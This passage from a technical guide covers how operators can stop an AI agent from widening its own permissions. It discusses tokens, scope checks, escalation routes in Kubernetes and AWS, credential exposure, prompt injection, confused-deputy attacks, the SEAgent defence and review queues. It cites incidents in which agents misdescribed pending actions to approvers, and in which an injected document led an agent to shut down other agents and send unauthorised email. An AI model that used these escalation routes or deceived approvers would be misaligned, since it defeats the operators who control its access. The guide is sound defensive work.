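  "jti": "7f3c9a52"
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The service that issued the token |
| `sub` (subject) | The sandbox that may use it |
| `aud` (audience) | The server that should accept it |
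| `scope` | The operations it allows |
| `iat` and `exp` | When it was issued and when it expires, in seconds since 1970 |
| `jti` | A unique ID, used in logs and lists of revoked tokens |

Code in the agent process can read these fields and could add `policy:write` to its own copy, but the copy would no longer match its signature. TapPass signs tokens with ES256, which uses a private key to sign and a public key to check the signature. Servers that check tokens need only the public key, so an attacker who takes over such a server can't use that key to issue new tokens.

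### What the server checks

When the agent asks to save a draft, the gateway goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that the token uses ES256 and verifies the signature with the control plane's public key.
2. It checks that `iss` names the company's control plane and `aud` names this gateway.
3. It checks that the token hasn't expired.
4. It looks up the scope that saving a draft requires, `draft:save`, and finds it in the token.
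5. It checks the details of the request against the agent's policy, such as whether the ticket is in the agent's own queue.

If the agent's process sends the same token to the admin API, the outcome should be different:

| Check | Saving a draft | Changing a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, issuer and expiry | Pass | Pass |
| Audience | Pass | Fails, if the admin API has its own audience |
| Scope | `draft:save` is present | `policy:write` is missing |
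| Result | The gateway saves the draft | The admin API refuses |

If the admin API and the gateway use the same audience, only the scope check stops the admin request. A developer could write that check like this:

```python
@app.post("/api/v1/admin/policies")
def change_policy(request):
    claims = verify(request.token)    # signature, issuer, audience, expiry
    if "policy:write" not in claims["scope"].split():
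        raise Forbidden()
    ...
```

Without the two lines after `verify`, this endpoint would accept any valid token, and every agent with one would have admin rights. Those lines are easy to leave out because `verify` already checks so much. Skyfire's *Verify and Extract Data from Tokens*, for example, tells servers to check the signature, algorithm, issuer, audience, subject, expiry and token ID, among other fields. Those checks establish that the token is genuine, current and meant for this server, but not that its holder may change a policy.

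It's safer for the server to refuse every request to an endpoint with no required scope on record, because a forgotten scope then causes an error that somebody will notice. The code also splits the scope into separate words, because a plain text search for `policy:write` would match a longer name such as `policy:write-comment`.

LatchGate returns 401 if the token is invalid or expired, and 403 if the token is valid but the policy doesn't permit the action. A 401 can have an innocent cause, such as a late renewal. A 403 on an admin path should set off the control plane's alert for admin requests.

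### Ordinary permissions that amount to admin rights

A token can lead to admin rights even if nothing in its scope mentions administration. Several permissions with ordinary names have this effect:

| Permission | How it can lead to admin rights | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Create tokens | The holder issues a token for a more powerful account | Let only the control plane issue tokens |
| Assign roles | The holder gives an admin role to a program it controls | Let nobody assign permissions they lack |
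| Read stored secrets | One of the secrets is an admin credential | Keep admin credentials in a separate store |
| Start jobs | The job runs under a more powerful account | Fix the account that each job uses |
| Edit the policy repository | The control plane loads the edited policy automatically | Keep the policy where the agent can't write |

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines. Its administrators define roles, which are lists of permissions, and bind them to users or programs. According to Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, the API server doesn't let anyone create or bind a role containing permissions they lack. For example, a user who can't list secrets across the cluster can't create a role that allows it.

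The two exceptions are users with the `escalate` verb, who can put any permission into a role, and users with the `bind` verb, who can assign a role without having its permissions. An agent that needs to edit roles should have neither verb, so that its edits can only pass on permissions it already has.

An agent can get around this safeguard if its token carries certain other permissions. According to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, anyone who can start a workload in a namespace (a section of the cluster) can run it under any service account there, and so use that account's permissions. Anyone who can list secrets can also read their contents, which can include account credentials. Kubernetes leaves secrets out of its built-in read-only role for this reason.

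Some permissions also allow more than their names suggest. Permission to `get` `nodes/proxy` looks like read access, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, it allows commands to run in every workload on a machine, bypassing the audit log. An agent should have none of these permissions unless its work requires them, and an agent that must start workloads should have its own namespace with no powerful service accounts.

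Role passing is a similar risk in Amazon's cloud service, AWS. A developer who sets up a server or a cloud function can assign it a role if they have the `iam:PassRole` permission. AWS gives the example of Alice, who is not allowed to use the storage service S3. If she can pass a role with S3 access to a service that runs her job, the service can use S3 on her behalf. AWS leaves it to administrators to ensure the role has no more permissions than Alice should have.

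AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* recommends naming the roles each user may pass, because a wildcard would let the user pass any role in the account. If developers create their own roles, administrators can require a permissions boundary, which limits what those roles can do. Organisation-wide policies can also protect the security team's roles. Passing a role leaves no log entry of its own, so auditors have to check the entry for the server or function that received the role.

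### Can permitted calls add more permissions?

Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. For example, to run a cloud function under a new role, a user needs permission both to create the function and to pass the role. A reviewer has to ask whether any sequence of calls the token permits can enlarge the set of calls it permits, which is essentially Saltzer and Schroeder's question about O'Hara.

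To check whether a token's permissions can be used to gain more, the reviewer starts with those permissions and adds every permission that someone could gain by using them. The reviewer repeats this with the larger set until a round adds nothing new. The result is the closure of the original set. If the closure is the same as the original set, no known route leads to more permissions.

Suppose the company wants weekly ticket statistics, so it lets the support agent start jobs and choose the role for each one. One available role, meant for software deployment, can read stored secrets, and one of those secrets is an operator's key. Each rule below is an arrow in a small permission graph:

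```python
RULES = [
    ({"job:start", "role:pass"}, {"secret:read"}),  # use the deployment role
    ({"secret:read"}, {"policy:write"}),            # read the operator's key
    ({"policy:write"}, {"mail:send"}),              # permit the mail tool
]

def closure(permissions):
    held = set(permissions)
    while True:
        gained = set()
        for needed, gives in RULES:
            if needed <= held:
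                gained |= gives - held
        if not gained:
            return held
        held |= gained
```

The agent starts with a token that grants `ticket:read`, `draft:save`, `job:start` and `role:pass`. The first round adds `secret:read`, the second adds `policy:write`, and the third adds `mail:send`. The fourth adds nothing, so the closure has seven permissions, compared with the token's four. The agent could therefore send external mail, although none of the token's four permissions refers to mail or policy.

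Removing `role:pass` breaks the chain. The company can instead run every job under a role that only counts tickets. The job might still count tickets in queues that the agent can't read, which would slightly expand the agent's permissions. advancedweb.hu's *What is the iam:PassRole permission in AWS IAM* (2025) suggests treating the permissions of any role an identity can pass as that identity's own. The operator should do the same by listing the ticket counts in the agent's policy and deciding whether the agent should have them.

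If the list of rules is incomplete, the test can make a dangerous set of permissions look safe. The list also goes out of date. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a wildcard permission covers types of object that don't exist yet, so a software update can widen a role that nobody has edited. Operators should name each permission exactly and repeat the test after every change to the policy or the services behind it.

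Agents with few permissions are easier to check. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that users and programs used only 1% of their permissions. Each unused permission the operator removes leaves one fewer starting point for a chain like this.

### How long a stolen token works

TapPass designed its tokens so that servers can check them offline, using a stored copy of the public key. Krutrim's *How offline token verification works (and why it's fast)* (2026) reports about 0.05 milliseconds for such a check, though Krutrim sells a token service and took the measurement itself.

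The drawback is that a server that checks tokens offline keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires. If an attacker has copied the support agent's token and the operator revokes it at a random moment in its five-minute life, the attacker can keep using it for 2.5 minutes on average and 5 minutes at most. At 10 calls a second, that allows 1,500 calls on average and up to 3,000.

The average is somewhat longer if the host renews tokens early to avoid gaps. If it gets a new token every four minutes, the latest one always has between one and five minutes left, or three on average. Many servers also accept tokens for a short time after expiry to allow for clock differences. All of these figures measure time from the revocation, so they leave out whatever the attacker did before anyone noticed.

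The operator can shorten this period, but each method has a cost:

| Method | How long a revoked token keeps working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens, checked offline | Up to 5 minutes | None beyond normal renewal |
| One-minute tokens, checked offline | Up to 1 minute | Five times as many renewals, and even a short outage stops the agents |
| A list of revoked token IDs on every server | Until the updated list arrives | Every server has to receive and store the list |
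| A call to the issuer for every request | Until the next request | A delay on every request, and the agents stop if the issuer is down |

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, cites a median of 53 milliseconds for a comparable lookup, in which a gateway asks a cloud service whether to permit a tool call. An agent that makes 10 calls a second, one after another, would slow to about 6.5 if each call took 53 milliseconds longer. The delay matters little for the support agent, which spends most of its time waiting for the model. A busier agent could use offline checks for reading and ask the issuer only before calls that change or send something.

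LatchGate checks its own leases, so it can revoke them immediately. Each lease contains an epoch number. When an operator revokes all leases, LatchGate raises the current number and rejects leases from earlier epochs. This also cuts off agents that were behaving normally, so it suits emergencies better than a problem with one agent.

A limit on the number of calls also helps. If a LatchGate lease had a budget of 100 calls, a thief couldn't make 3,000. LatchGate has to keep the count in a shared store, and it refuses calls if the store is unavailable.

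### Binding a token to a key

A copied token is much less useful if the server also requires a key that the thief doesn't have. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define an internet standard for this. The client creates a pair of keys, and the issuer ties the token to the public one. For each request, the client uses the private key to sign a short proof:

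```json
{
  "jti": "c81e0b6d",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://gateway.example.com/v1/messages",
  "iat": 1791367260,
  "ath": "<hash of the token>"
}
```

The server verifies the signature and checks that the proof is recent. It also checks that the method (`htm`) and address (`htu`) match the request, that `ath` matches the token, and that the key is the one tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't use it, because they can't sign a new proof.

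The proof doesn't cover the request body, where MCP puts the tool name. A proof made for `read_ticket` would also be valid for a call to `save_draft`. Servers can limit the risk by storing the ID of each proof they accept and rejecting any proof that reuses one.

DPoP gives much less protection if the attacker can run code in the agent process. Fett and colleagues say that DPoP's security is then no longer guaranteed. If the private key is in the process's memory, the attacker can copy it along with the token. Keeping the key in a hardware module or a separate program can prevent copying, but the attacker can still use that module or program to sign proofs while the agent is running.

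An attacker could also prepare proofs with future timestamps and use them elsewhere later. To prevent this, the server can supply an unpredictable value that every new proof must include. Even without this value, each proof works with only one token, so proofs prepared for a five-minute token soon become useless. For agents with such short-lived tokens, DPoP mainly protects against leaks through logs and other servers, but it adds more protection for credentials that last for days.

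### Renewal and sub-agents

Many clients get new access tokens themselves by using a refresh token, a longer-lived credential. Anyone who steals the refresh token can do the same, so short-lived access tokens don't help much if the refresh token is stored next to them. TapPass's agents get new tokens along with their policy updates, so the agent process needs neither a refresh token nor network access to the token service.

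An agent may also start sub-agents. The support agent might use one to sort incoming tickets, which requires only `ticket:read`. In TapPass's design, a sub-agent always gets fewer permissions than its parent, and the policy records the chain of parents. The agent can't issue tokens, so the control plane or the host has to create the sub-agent's token.

ZAP's *cap* (2026), a small open-source package, lets the holder of a token issue a narrower one. It stores permissions as bits in a number. If reading is 1, saving is 2 and sending is 4, the support agent's token, which allows reading and saving, has the value 3. A sub-agent's token that listed reading and sending would have the value 5, but it would share only the reading bit with the support agent's token. The verifier follows the chain back to the original token and checks each signature, the permissions the tokens share, and whether any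 token has expired or been revoked.

An agent can't gain permissions by issuing tokens this way, because no combination of the narrower tokens allows more than its own token does. But the rule must also prevent a sub-agent's token from outliving its parent's or working for other tickets, and make all the sub-agents share one call budget. Without a shared budget, an agent limited to 100 calls could start ten sub-agents and make 1,000.

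### A proxy that adds the credentials

The agent often needs outside services that require their own keys. Permit's *HTTP Egress Proxy* describes a proxy that stores these keys and adds them to requests after they leave the agent. If the support agent used a translation service, for example, its process would send the request without the service's key. The proxy would check the request against the agent's rules, add the key and forward it.

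The agent still needs a short-lived token for the proxy, but that token doesn't work at the translation service. An attacker who controlled the agent process could request translations only through the proxy, within its rules, and only until the operator cut off access. The operator should also give the proxy a key with few permissions, so that a mistake in the proxy's rules does less damage.

This works only if the proxy can change the request, which requires decrypting HTTPS. The proxy must also send each key only to the service it belongs to, or the agent could direct the key to another server. A service may also repeat the key in its response, for instance in a detailed error message. Permit's proxy tries to remove keys from responses but isn't guaranteed to find them all, so operators should block any endpoint that returns the headers it received. Operators should also turn on Permit's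 key vault, because Permit encrypts stored keys only when the vault is on.

### The aiAuthZ gateway and its tests

Kodathala's aiAuthZ stores credentials and checks who is giving the agent instructions. It is a gateway on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for changing the gateway's policy. Each user signs every message to the agent with their own secret key. The signature covers the user's ID, the session, the message, the time and a number that the gateway accepts only once.

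Each tool call must refer to the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the permissions of the person who sent that message. It checks whether the person's role allows the tool, whether arguments such as the file path or recipient are acceptable, and whether there have been too many calls. If the call needs a stored secret, the agent supplies only the secret's name, and the gateway fills in the value after permitting the call.

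Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios based on incidents with real agents, running each scenario five times. Fourteen models completed all eight. Without the gateway, these models avoided the dangerous call in between 38% and 100% of the scenarios. The gateway blocked every dangerous call they made. As Kodathala points out, this is expected from a policy that forbids those calls, but it means the outcome no longer depends on the choice of model. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, not counting the network trip to the gateway.

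A comparison of three designs on nine incidents is more informative:

| Design | Incidents blocked |
|---|---|
| aiAuthZ, with verified senders and rules for arguments | 9 of 9 |
| Rules for arguments only | 4 of 9 |
| Delegation tokens only | 0 of 9 |

In the five incidents that the argument rules missed, someone posed as the agent's owner and asked for something the owner was allowed to do. Rules that ignore the sender must permit or forbid such a call for everyone. The delegation tokens blocked nothing because they carried no argument rules. Kodathala notes that such tokens are meant to work alongside a policy engine. For this test, Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the two rival designs instead of running the original software.

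Verifying who sent a message matters most for an assistant in a shared chat, where the owner may run commands but a guest may not. It would help the support agent less, because that agent has the same permissions whoever wrote the ticket.

They also don't help if an authorised user asks the agent to read a document containing the malicious text. Kodathala tested this case with AgentDojo's banking tasks, using two models and 20 attacks per setup. Neither model completed an attack even without a defence, so the gateway had little room to improve the result. It blocked seven calls that would have served the attacker, because the payee wasn't on a list of known payees or another rule forbade the call. It also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80% for both models.

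The gateway controls only the calls that go through it. In trials with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in shell and file tools switched on, and the models used those tools without contacting the gateway. Operators can find such tools with the scanner that comes with aiAuthZ, and can put the agent on a network where the gateway is the only way out. Keeping secrets on the gateway also leaves any tool that bypasses it without keys to use.

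These tests are only indirect evidence that an agent can't widen its own permissions. They measured whether the gateway refused forbidden calls, but none gave an attacker control of the agent's machine to search for other credentials.

### Other credentials within reach

A token without admin scope is little use if the agent can find one with more permissions on the same machine. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause the system to do, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. This authority can be much greater than what the agent's own token allows.

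One example is a coding assistant that uses its owner's GitHub login. An older type of GitHub token with broad repository access lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its owner can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A newer, fine-grained token can restrict the assistant to reading that one repository.

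Credentials tend to collect in a few places:

| Where they are | What the agent might find | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Keys passed on by the program that started the agent | Start with an empty environment and add only the variables the agent needs |
| Home directories | A developer's logins for cloud services, GitHub or the control plane | Give the agent its own user and an empty home directory |
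| Project folders | Keys in configuration files | Move the keys to the proxy and replace any that the agent could have read |
| Cloud metadata service | Temporary credentials for the machine's role | Block its address and give the machine a role with few permissions |
| Kubernetes token file | Credentials for a service account | Set `automountServiceAccountToken: false` |

Moving a key out of a project folder may not be enough, because older copies can remain in the version history. The operator should therefore cancel the old key and issue a new one.

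The metadata service is easy to overlook because its credentials aren't stored in a file. AWS provides the credentials for a server's role at an internal address so that programs on the server don't need a stored key. An agent on that server can request them too, so the egress proxy and the firewall should both block that address.

By default, Kubernetes puts a service account's token into each workload. The setting in the table turns this off, and workloads that need a token can still request one in their own configuration.

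The most dangerous credential an agent running under TapPass could find would be an operator's session token, which has admin rights and lasts longer than five minutes. An operator might leave one behind after logging in on the agent's machine to fix a problem. Operators should manage agents from a different machine. The closure test should start from every credential the agent can read, because a forgotten admin login gives the agent `policy:write` even if its own token doesn't.

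## Requests that travel through people, files and other agents

Even if the client library, network rules and token limits all work as intended, the support agent's permissions can grow if someone or something with more authority acts on what it writes. An operator may read its message and widen the policy, a trusted program may load a file it edited, or a more powerful agent may carry out its request.

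The layers described so far don't prevent an agent from sending a request through a person, a file or another agent, because it uses only permissions it already has, such as permission to save a draft or write to a folder. Whoever receives the agent's output has to guard against such requests.

### Persuading an operator

The simplest request is a note in a draft that asks for permission to send mail. The operator can't tell from the text whether the model produced the idea or an attacker planted it through a ticket. The note may also be persuasive. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) cites work by Salvi and colleagues as evidence that language models outperform people at targeted persuasion. But operators can check many claims about access. If the note mentions forty delayed tickets, for example, the operator can count them in the ticket system.

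Agents have also described their own requests wrongly. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) cites a 2025 report from Checkmarx, a security company, about agents that misstated a pending action to the person approving it. It also cites released products in which the call that ran differed from the one the person had approved. To prevent both problems, software outside the agent should record the exact request, show that record to the operator, and carry out only what it recorded.

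The operator's answer to a permission request needs protection too. *Approve What, Exactly?* draws on two cases from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week exercise in attacking agents. In one, an outsider took the owner's display name in a chat, and the agent reassigned admin access. In the other, an agent twice asked for confirmation of a destructive reset, but the outsider who had requested the reset gave both answers. A chat reply should therefore never change permissions. In TapPass's design, the operator has to log in with a second factor, and the agent has no admin access to hand over.

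A careful operator can still be wrong, so there should be some limits the operator cannot change. TapPass lets a company list forbidden capabilities for each type of agent. If the company forbids external messaging for all support agents, an exception request cannot lift the ban. Someone has to edit that agent type's definition, which TapPass treats as a separately audited compliance task.

NVIDIA's policy prover for OpenShell uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions stay within limits the operator has set. It can catch a change that grants more than the operator realised, but it covers only the permissions in its model. Neither safeguard stops an operator from granting an unwise permission within those limits.

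### Refused calls in a review queue

An agent can also make a request without writing to anyone, by calling an unknown tool. TapPass' *Runtime Tool Discovery & Catalog Promotion* (2026), a design draft, sets out how such a call reaches the review queue:

1. The gateway records the tool's name and its schema, which describes the arguments the tool takes.
2. A background task adds the tool to the organisation's catalogue as "pending", noting which agents tried it and how often.
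3. The gateway blocks the call.
4. An operator sees the entry in a review queue, along with sample arguments.
5. The operator approves the tool, narrows its schema before approving it, denies it, or leaves it pending.

This seems to contradict TapPass's claim that the agent has no upward channel. TapPass's client has no function for requesting permissions, but a call to an unknown tool has much the same effect because it prompts the operator for a decision. The agent supplies the name, schema and sample arguments that the operator sees, and can raise the number of attempts by retrying. TapPass also suggests showing operators which agents are waiting, so that they know there is pressure to decide.

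In TapPass's defence, the blocked call changes no permissions. A person has to decide whether to approve the tool, and approval only allows it to exist in the organisation. The agent's token must still allow the tool, and the gateway still checks the arguments of each call. If the support agent's policy forbids `send_mail`, the agent can't use it even after the tool is approved in the catalogue.

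The defence is right if an upward channel means a way to gain permissions without an outside decision. But the queue lets the agent ask for more permissions, so TapPass can claim only that the agent can't grant them to itself. Operators should treat everything the agent supplied as unverified, compare the schema with the tool's own documentation, and not take the number of attempts as a sign of need.

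OpenShell's queue affects permissions more directly. By default, OpenShell blocks connections to unlisted destinations and shows them to the operator. According to NVIDIA, approving a destination adds it to that sandbox's policy, where it survives restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. A destination the agent needed once can therefore stay open for weeks. NVIDIA recommends such approvals for exploratory work. For regular use, the operator should write a rule with narrow paths and recreate the sandbox to clear the old approvals.

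An optional OpenShell feature lets the agent draft the rule. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* tells reviewers to judge the rule and treat the agent's explanation as supporting context. This is good advice for any review queue, because only the rule takes effect when the operator approves it.

### Files that a more trusted program reads

An agent that can write to a project folder may be able to edit files that other programs later run or load. Those programs then act on the agent's text with their own permissions.

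NIST's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its sandbox protected one settings file but not another if that other file didn't exist when the sandbox started. Malicious code in the sandbox could create the missing file and add commands that would run with the host's privileges when someone restarted Claude Code. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw. A list of protected files can easily miss one, so it's safer to make the whole settings directory read-only and give the agent a separate folder for its work.

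The same problem can affect the policy itself. A valid signature shows only that the control plane issued the policy. If the agent can edit the source files the operator builds the policy from, the control plane will sign the agent's change.

Such a change may not look like a new permission. TapPass lets customers classify their own tools in `tools.yaml`, and one of its examples reclassifies a Slack tool from external to internal messaging. Reclassifying the mail tool the same way would exempt it from any rule about external messages. Operators should keep these files in a repository that the agent can't write to, and require a second person to review classification changes.

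A coding agent may edit files of this kind as part of its normal work. Jha and colleagues note that highly autonomous agents edit build pipelines and the templates that set up cloud infrastructure, while people review only the finished result, such as a proposed code change. A build server may test the agent's new build script by running it before anyone has read it. The server should therefore take its pipeline definition from a branch the agent can't change and run the agent's code without any valuable credentials.

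| File | What reads it later | What an edit could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings that contain start-up commands | A program on the host | Run commands outside the sandbox | Make the directory read-only |
| Build script or pipeline definition | The build server | Use the server's credentials | Use a protected branch and withhold credentials |
| Policy source or tool classification | The control plane | Widen the agent's policy | Use a separate repository and require review |
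| Instruction file, such as `AGENTS.md` | Other agents | Redirect an agent with more permissions | Review changes as carefully as code |

To find these files, the operator needs a list of every folder the agent can write to and a list of every file that the host and the operator's pipeline execute or load. The second list has to include files that other files import, and files that a program looks for even if they don't exist yet. A short script can then compare the two lists:

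```python
from pathlib import Path

for name in LOADED_BY_TRUSTED_PROGRAMS:
    for path in (Path(name), Path(name).resolve()):
        for folder in AGENT_CAN_WRITE:
            if path.is_relative_to(folder):
                print(f"The agent can change {name}")
```

The script checks each path as written and again after `resolve()` has followed any symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A link in a protected folder may lead to a file the agent can edit. A link in the agent's own folder may lead to a protected file, and the agent could replace that link. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites a related problem that Wiz Research reported in 2026, in which a link resolved differently from what the approval dialog had shown.

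OpenShell's defaults remove many of the overlaps. According to NVIDIA, system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` are read-only because an agent that could write there might replace programs or change which certificates the machine trusts. The agent can still write to its working directory and `/tmp`, so the operator should check for trusted programs that load files from either. OpenShell's program fingerprints don't help if the agent changed a program before OpenShell first fingerprinted it.

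An agent can itself load an unsafe file. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, an agent saved a link to a document of rules that an outsider could still edit. Following instructions in the document, the agent tried to shut down other agents, removed users from a chat server and sent unauthorised emails. It also shared the document with other agents. If the agent had instead saved a copy its owner had reviewed, the outsider's later edits would not have reached it.

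### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which gave the problem its name, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also contained the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

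According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to the directory. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and couldn't specify which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

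In Hardy's solution, the user passes the compiler a capability, an object that both identifies the output file and grants the right to write to it. A user without access to the billing file could not pass a capability for it.

Suppose the company also runs an IT agent that can edit policies, and the support agent can send it messages. If the support agent asks the IT agent for permission to send mail, and the IT agent makes the change with its own token, the control plane receives a valid admin request that the limits on the support agent's token don't block.

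Following Hardy, the control plane should require the IT agent to present the support agent's token as well as its own, and accept only what both tokens allow. The request to edit the policy would then fail, but so would any legitimate job that the support agent can't do itself. For those jobs, the operator can define narrow operations with fixed arguments, much as the OpenSSH monitor does for its child process. The simplest option is to give no agent the right to edit policies.

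### Tracking influence between agents

Passing tokens along doesn't help if the more powerful agent is allowed to act for the user but gets its instructions from an attacker. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SEAgent, a system that tracks where an agent's instructions may have come from. It uses mandatory access control, meaning it enforces central rules that the programs under it can't override.

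Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. This is broader than gaining new permissions, because it includes misuse of permissions the agent already has. They distinguish five classes of attack:

| Attack class | Where the harmful instruction comes from |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | A malicious user's request |
| Indirect prompt injection | The result of a tool call, such as the text of a ticket |
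| RAG poisoning | A database the agent searches for background information |
| Confused deputy | A message from another agent |
| Untrusted agent | The hidden instructions of an agent from a third party |

In one demonstration, a user installed a third-party web-search agent alongside an agent that controlled the door locks. The search agent had no access to the locks, but its hidden instructions made it ask the other agents to unlock the front door before each search, and the lock agent unlocked it.

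SEAgent records each round of work as a graph. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow shows each time information passes from one to another. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. Agents have a label for trustworthiness. The rule that covers the search agent looks like this, with the variables renamed:

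```
Goal deny
Path agent:$Sender -> * -> tool:$Action
Rule Sender.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND Action.sensitivity!="LOW"
```

`UNFILTERED` means nobody has verified the agent. The asterisk matches anything between the two ends of the path, so the rule applies even if the unverified agent goes through a trusted one. The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool matches the rule, so SEAgent blocks the call.

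A similar rule for tools would protect the support agent, whose tickets come from outside the company. If the ticket tool has the label `UNFILTERED` and the mail tool is highly sensitive, SEAgent blocks the mail tool after the agent has read a ticket, even if another agent makes the call. The support agent always starts with a ticket, so the operator would have to label `save_draft` as low sensitivity or SEAgent would block every draft. That label is reasonable as long as staff read the drafts.

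Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence. The figures show how often attacks succeeded:

| Test | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, indirect injection | 7–46% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, RAG poisoning | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |

The ranges cover different kinds of harm. IsolateGPT's range for RAG poisoning also depends on which part of the system read the poisoned text. A language model drafted SEAgent's labels and people corrected them, so the zeros show what the rules achieve when the labels are right.

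The effect on ordinary work was mixed. On API-Bank, a set of tool-use tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two harmless tasks. Both used Wikipedia, which had the label `UNFILTERED`, before recording health data or booking an appointment. In a second version of the test, with SEAgent's memory component carrying information from one round to the next, correctness averaged 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues call the difference modest, but on tasks with two tools, SEAgent's correctness was 50.0%, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected agent.

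The evidence is thinnest for attacks that pass through other agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they tested only the door-lock case. They also ran SEAgent on simulated tasks involving several agents, where it completed slightly more travel tasks and clearly more mortgage tasks than the baseline. But they turned off the labels and rules for those runs, so the results don't show how often the rules would block legitimate requests between agents.

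SEAgent also assumes that attackers can't interfere with the running software. An attacker who runs code in the agent process could leave messages out of the graph, so a gateway outside the process should build the graph. Agents that can exchange files outside the gateway could still influence each other unseen, so the operator should close off shared folders or record their use.

SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers, whereas the support agent's policy should forbid it. SEAgent's rules can also let the user decide, and one option is "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the other rules. Where an operator sets the limits, a user's approval should apply only once.

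### Approval without a person

If software can approve a request, it matters what the software bases its decision on. TapPass describes three optional exceptions to human review:

- **Tools from a registered server.** The operator has vouched for the server, so the approval doesn't rest on the agent's word, provided the agent can't register servers or change what they offer. TapPass calls all three exceptions optional but lists this one as automatic by default, so operators should check the setting.
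- **Tools that match the agent's declared capabilities.** TapPass leaves automatic approval off here and offers one-click approval in batches. If the agent's own code supplied the declaration, a match proves nothing.
- **Agents in shadow mode.** The gateway adds unknown tools to the queue but doesn't block them, so this mode is suitable only for tests without real data or real permissions.

A second model can also replace the reviewer, as in OpenAI's *Auto-review* for its coding agent Codex. If that model relies on the first agent's explanation, a persuasive one may be enough to get an action approved.

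An operator who avoids these arrangements, keeps the agent away from files that trusted programs load, and stops other agents from using their permissions on its behalf can claim that no program will grant the agent more permissions solely because it asks. The agent may still persuade people to grant them.

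## What the layers stop together, and how to test them

Suppose a ticket contains an instruction for the support agent to give itself permission to send external mail, and the company has set up every layer. The client library has no admin functions. The kernel filter lets the agent connect only to the egress proxy, and the proxy forwards requests only to `gateway.example.com`. The agent's token has no admin scope, and the admin API has its own host, `admin.example.com`.

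### One attempt, from the ticket to the refusal

If the agent has only its two fixed tools, the attempt ends before any admin request is sent. The model may output a call to `grant_permission`, but the library has no such function. In TapPass's design, the gateway also blocks the unknown tool and adds it to the review queue.

The other layers matter if the attacker can run code in the agent process, through a malicious package or a shell. This code can write its own request to add `send_mail` to the agent's permitted tools. Each layer then does the following:

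1. **Client library.** It has no effect, because the code doesn't use it, and it logs nothing.
2. **Kernel filter.** If the code connects directly to the admin API, the kernel refuses the connection. TapPass plans to record an event called `egress_denied_by_kernel`.
3. **Proxy.** If the code goes through the proxy, the kernel allows the connection, but the proxy refuses to forward the request because the host isn't on its list. The proxy logs the hostname and the refusal.
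4. **Token check.** The admin API never receives the request, so it has nothing to check or log. If the request did arrive, the API would refuse it because the token has the wrong audience and lacks `policy:write`.

The kernel filter or the proxy therefore determines the outcome, depending on the route the code takes. The policy stays the same, and the mail service still refuses the agent's mail.

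Because the request never arrives, the control plane's alert for admin requests doesn't go off. The operator needs a second alert for blocked connections to the admin API's address. The nftables rules shown earlier for the support agent drop packets without logging them, so the operator would have to add a logging rule.

### Removing one layer at a time

The table shows what happens to the same request, sent by code in the agent process, when some of the layers are missing.

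| What is missing | What refuses the request | Result | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Kernel filter or proxy | Policy unchanged | A refused connection |
| The library's restriction (it includes admin functions) | Kernel filter or proxy | Policy unchanged | A refused connection |
| Kernel filter | Token check | Policy unchanged | A refused admin request |
| Proxy's host list | Token check | Policy unchanged | A refused admin request |
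| Token check | Kernel filter or proxy | Policy unchanged | A refused connection |
| Kernel filter and token check | Nothing | The agent can send mail | A policy change under the agent's name |
| Proxy's host list and token check | Nothing | The agent can send mail | A policy change under the agent's name |

If any one layer is missing, the others still block the request. Including admin functions in the library would matter only for an agent with fixed tools, and the network rules and the token check would then have to block its request.

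These results depend on the network rules blocking the admin API. The wildcard in TapPass's sample allowlist could allow traffic to that API, which would leave only the token check.

### Do the layers fail independently?

With three layers, it's tempting to multiply their failure rates and get a very small number. This works only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. A simple formula also allows for a shared failure:

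P = c + (1 − c) · p1 · p2 · p3

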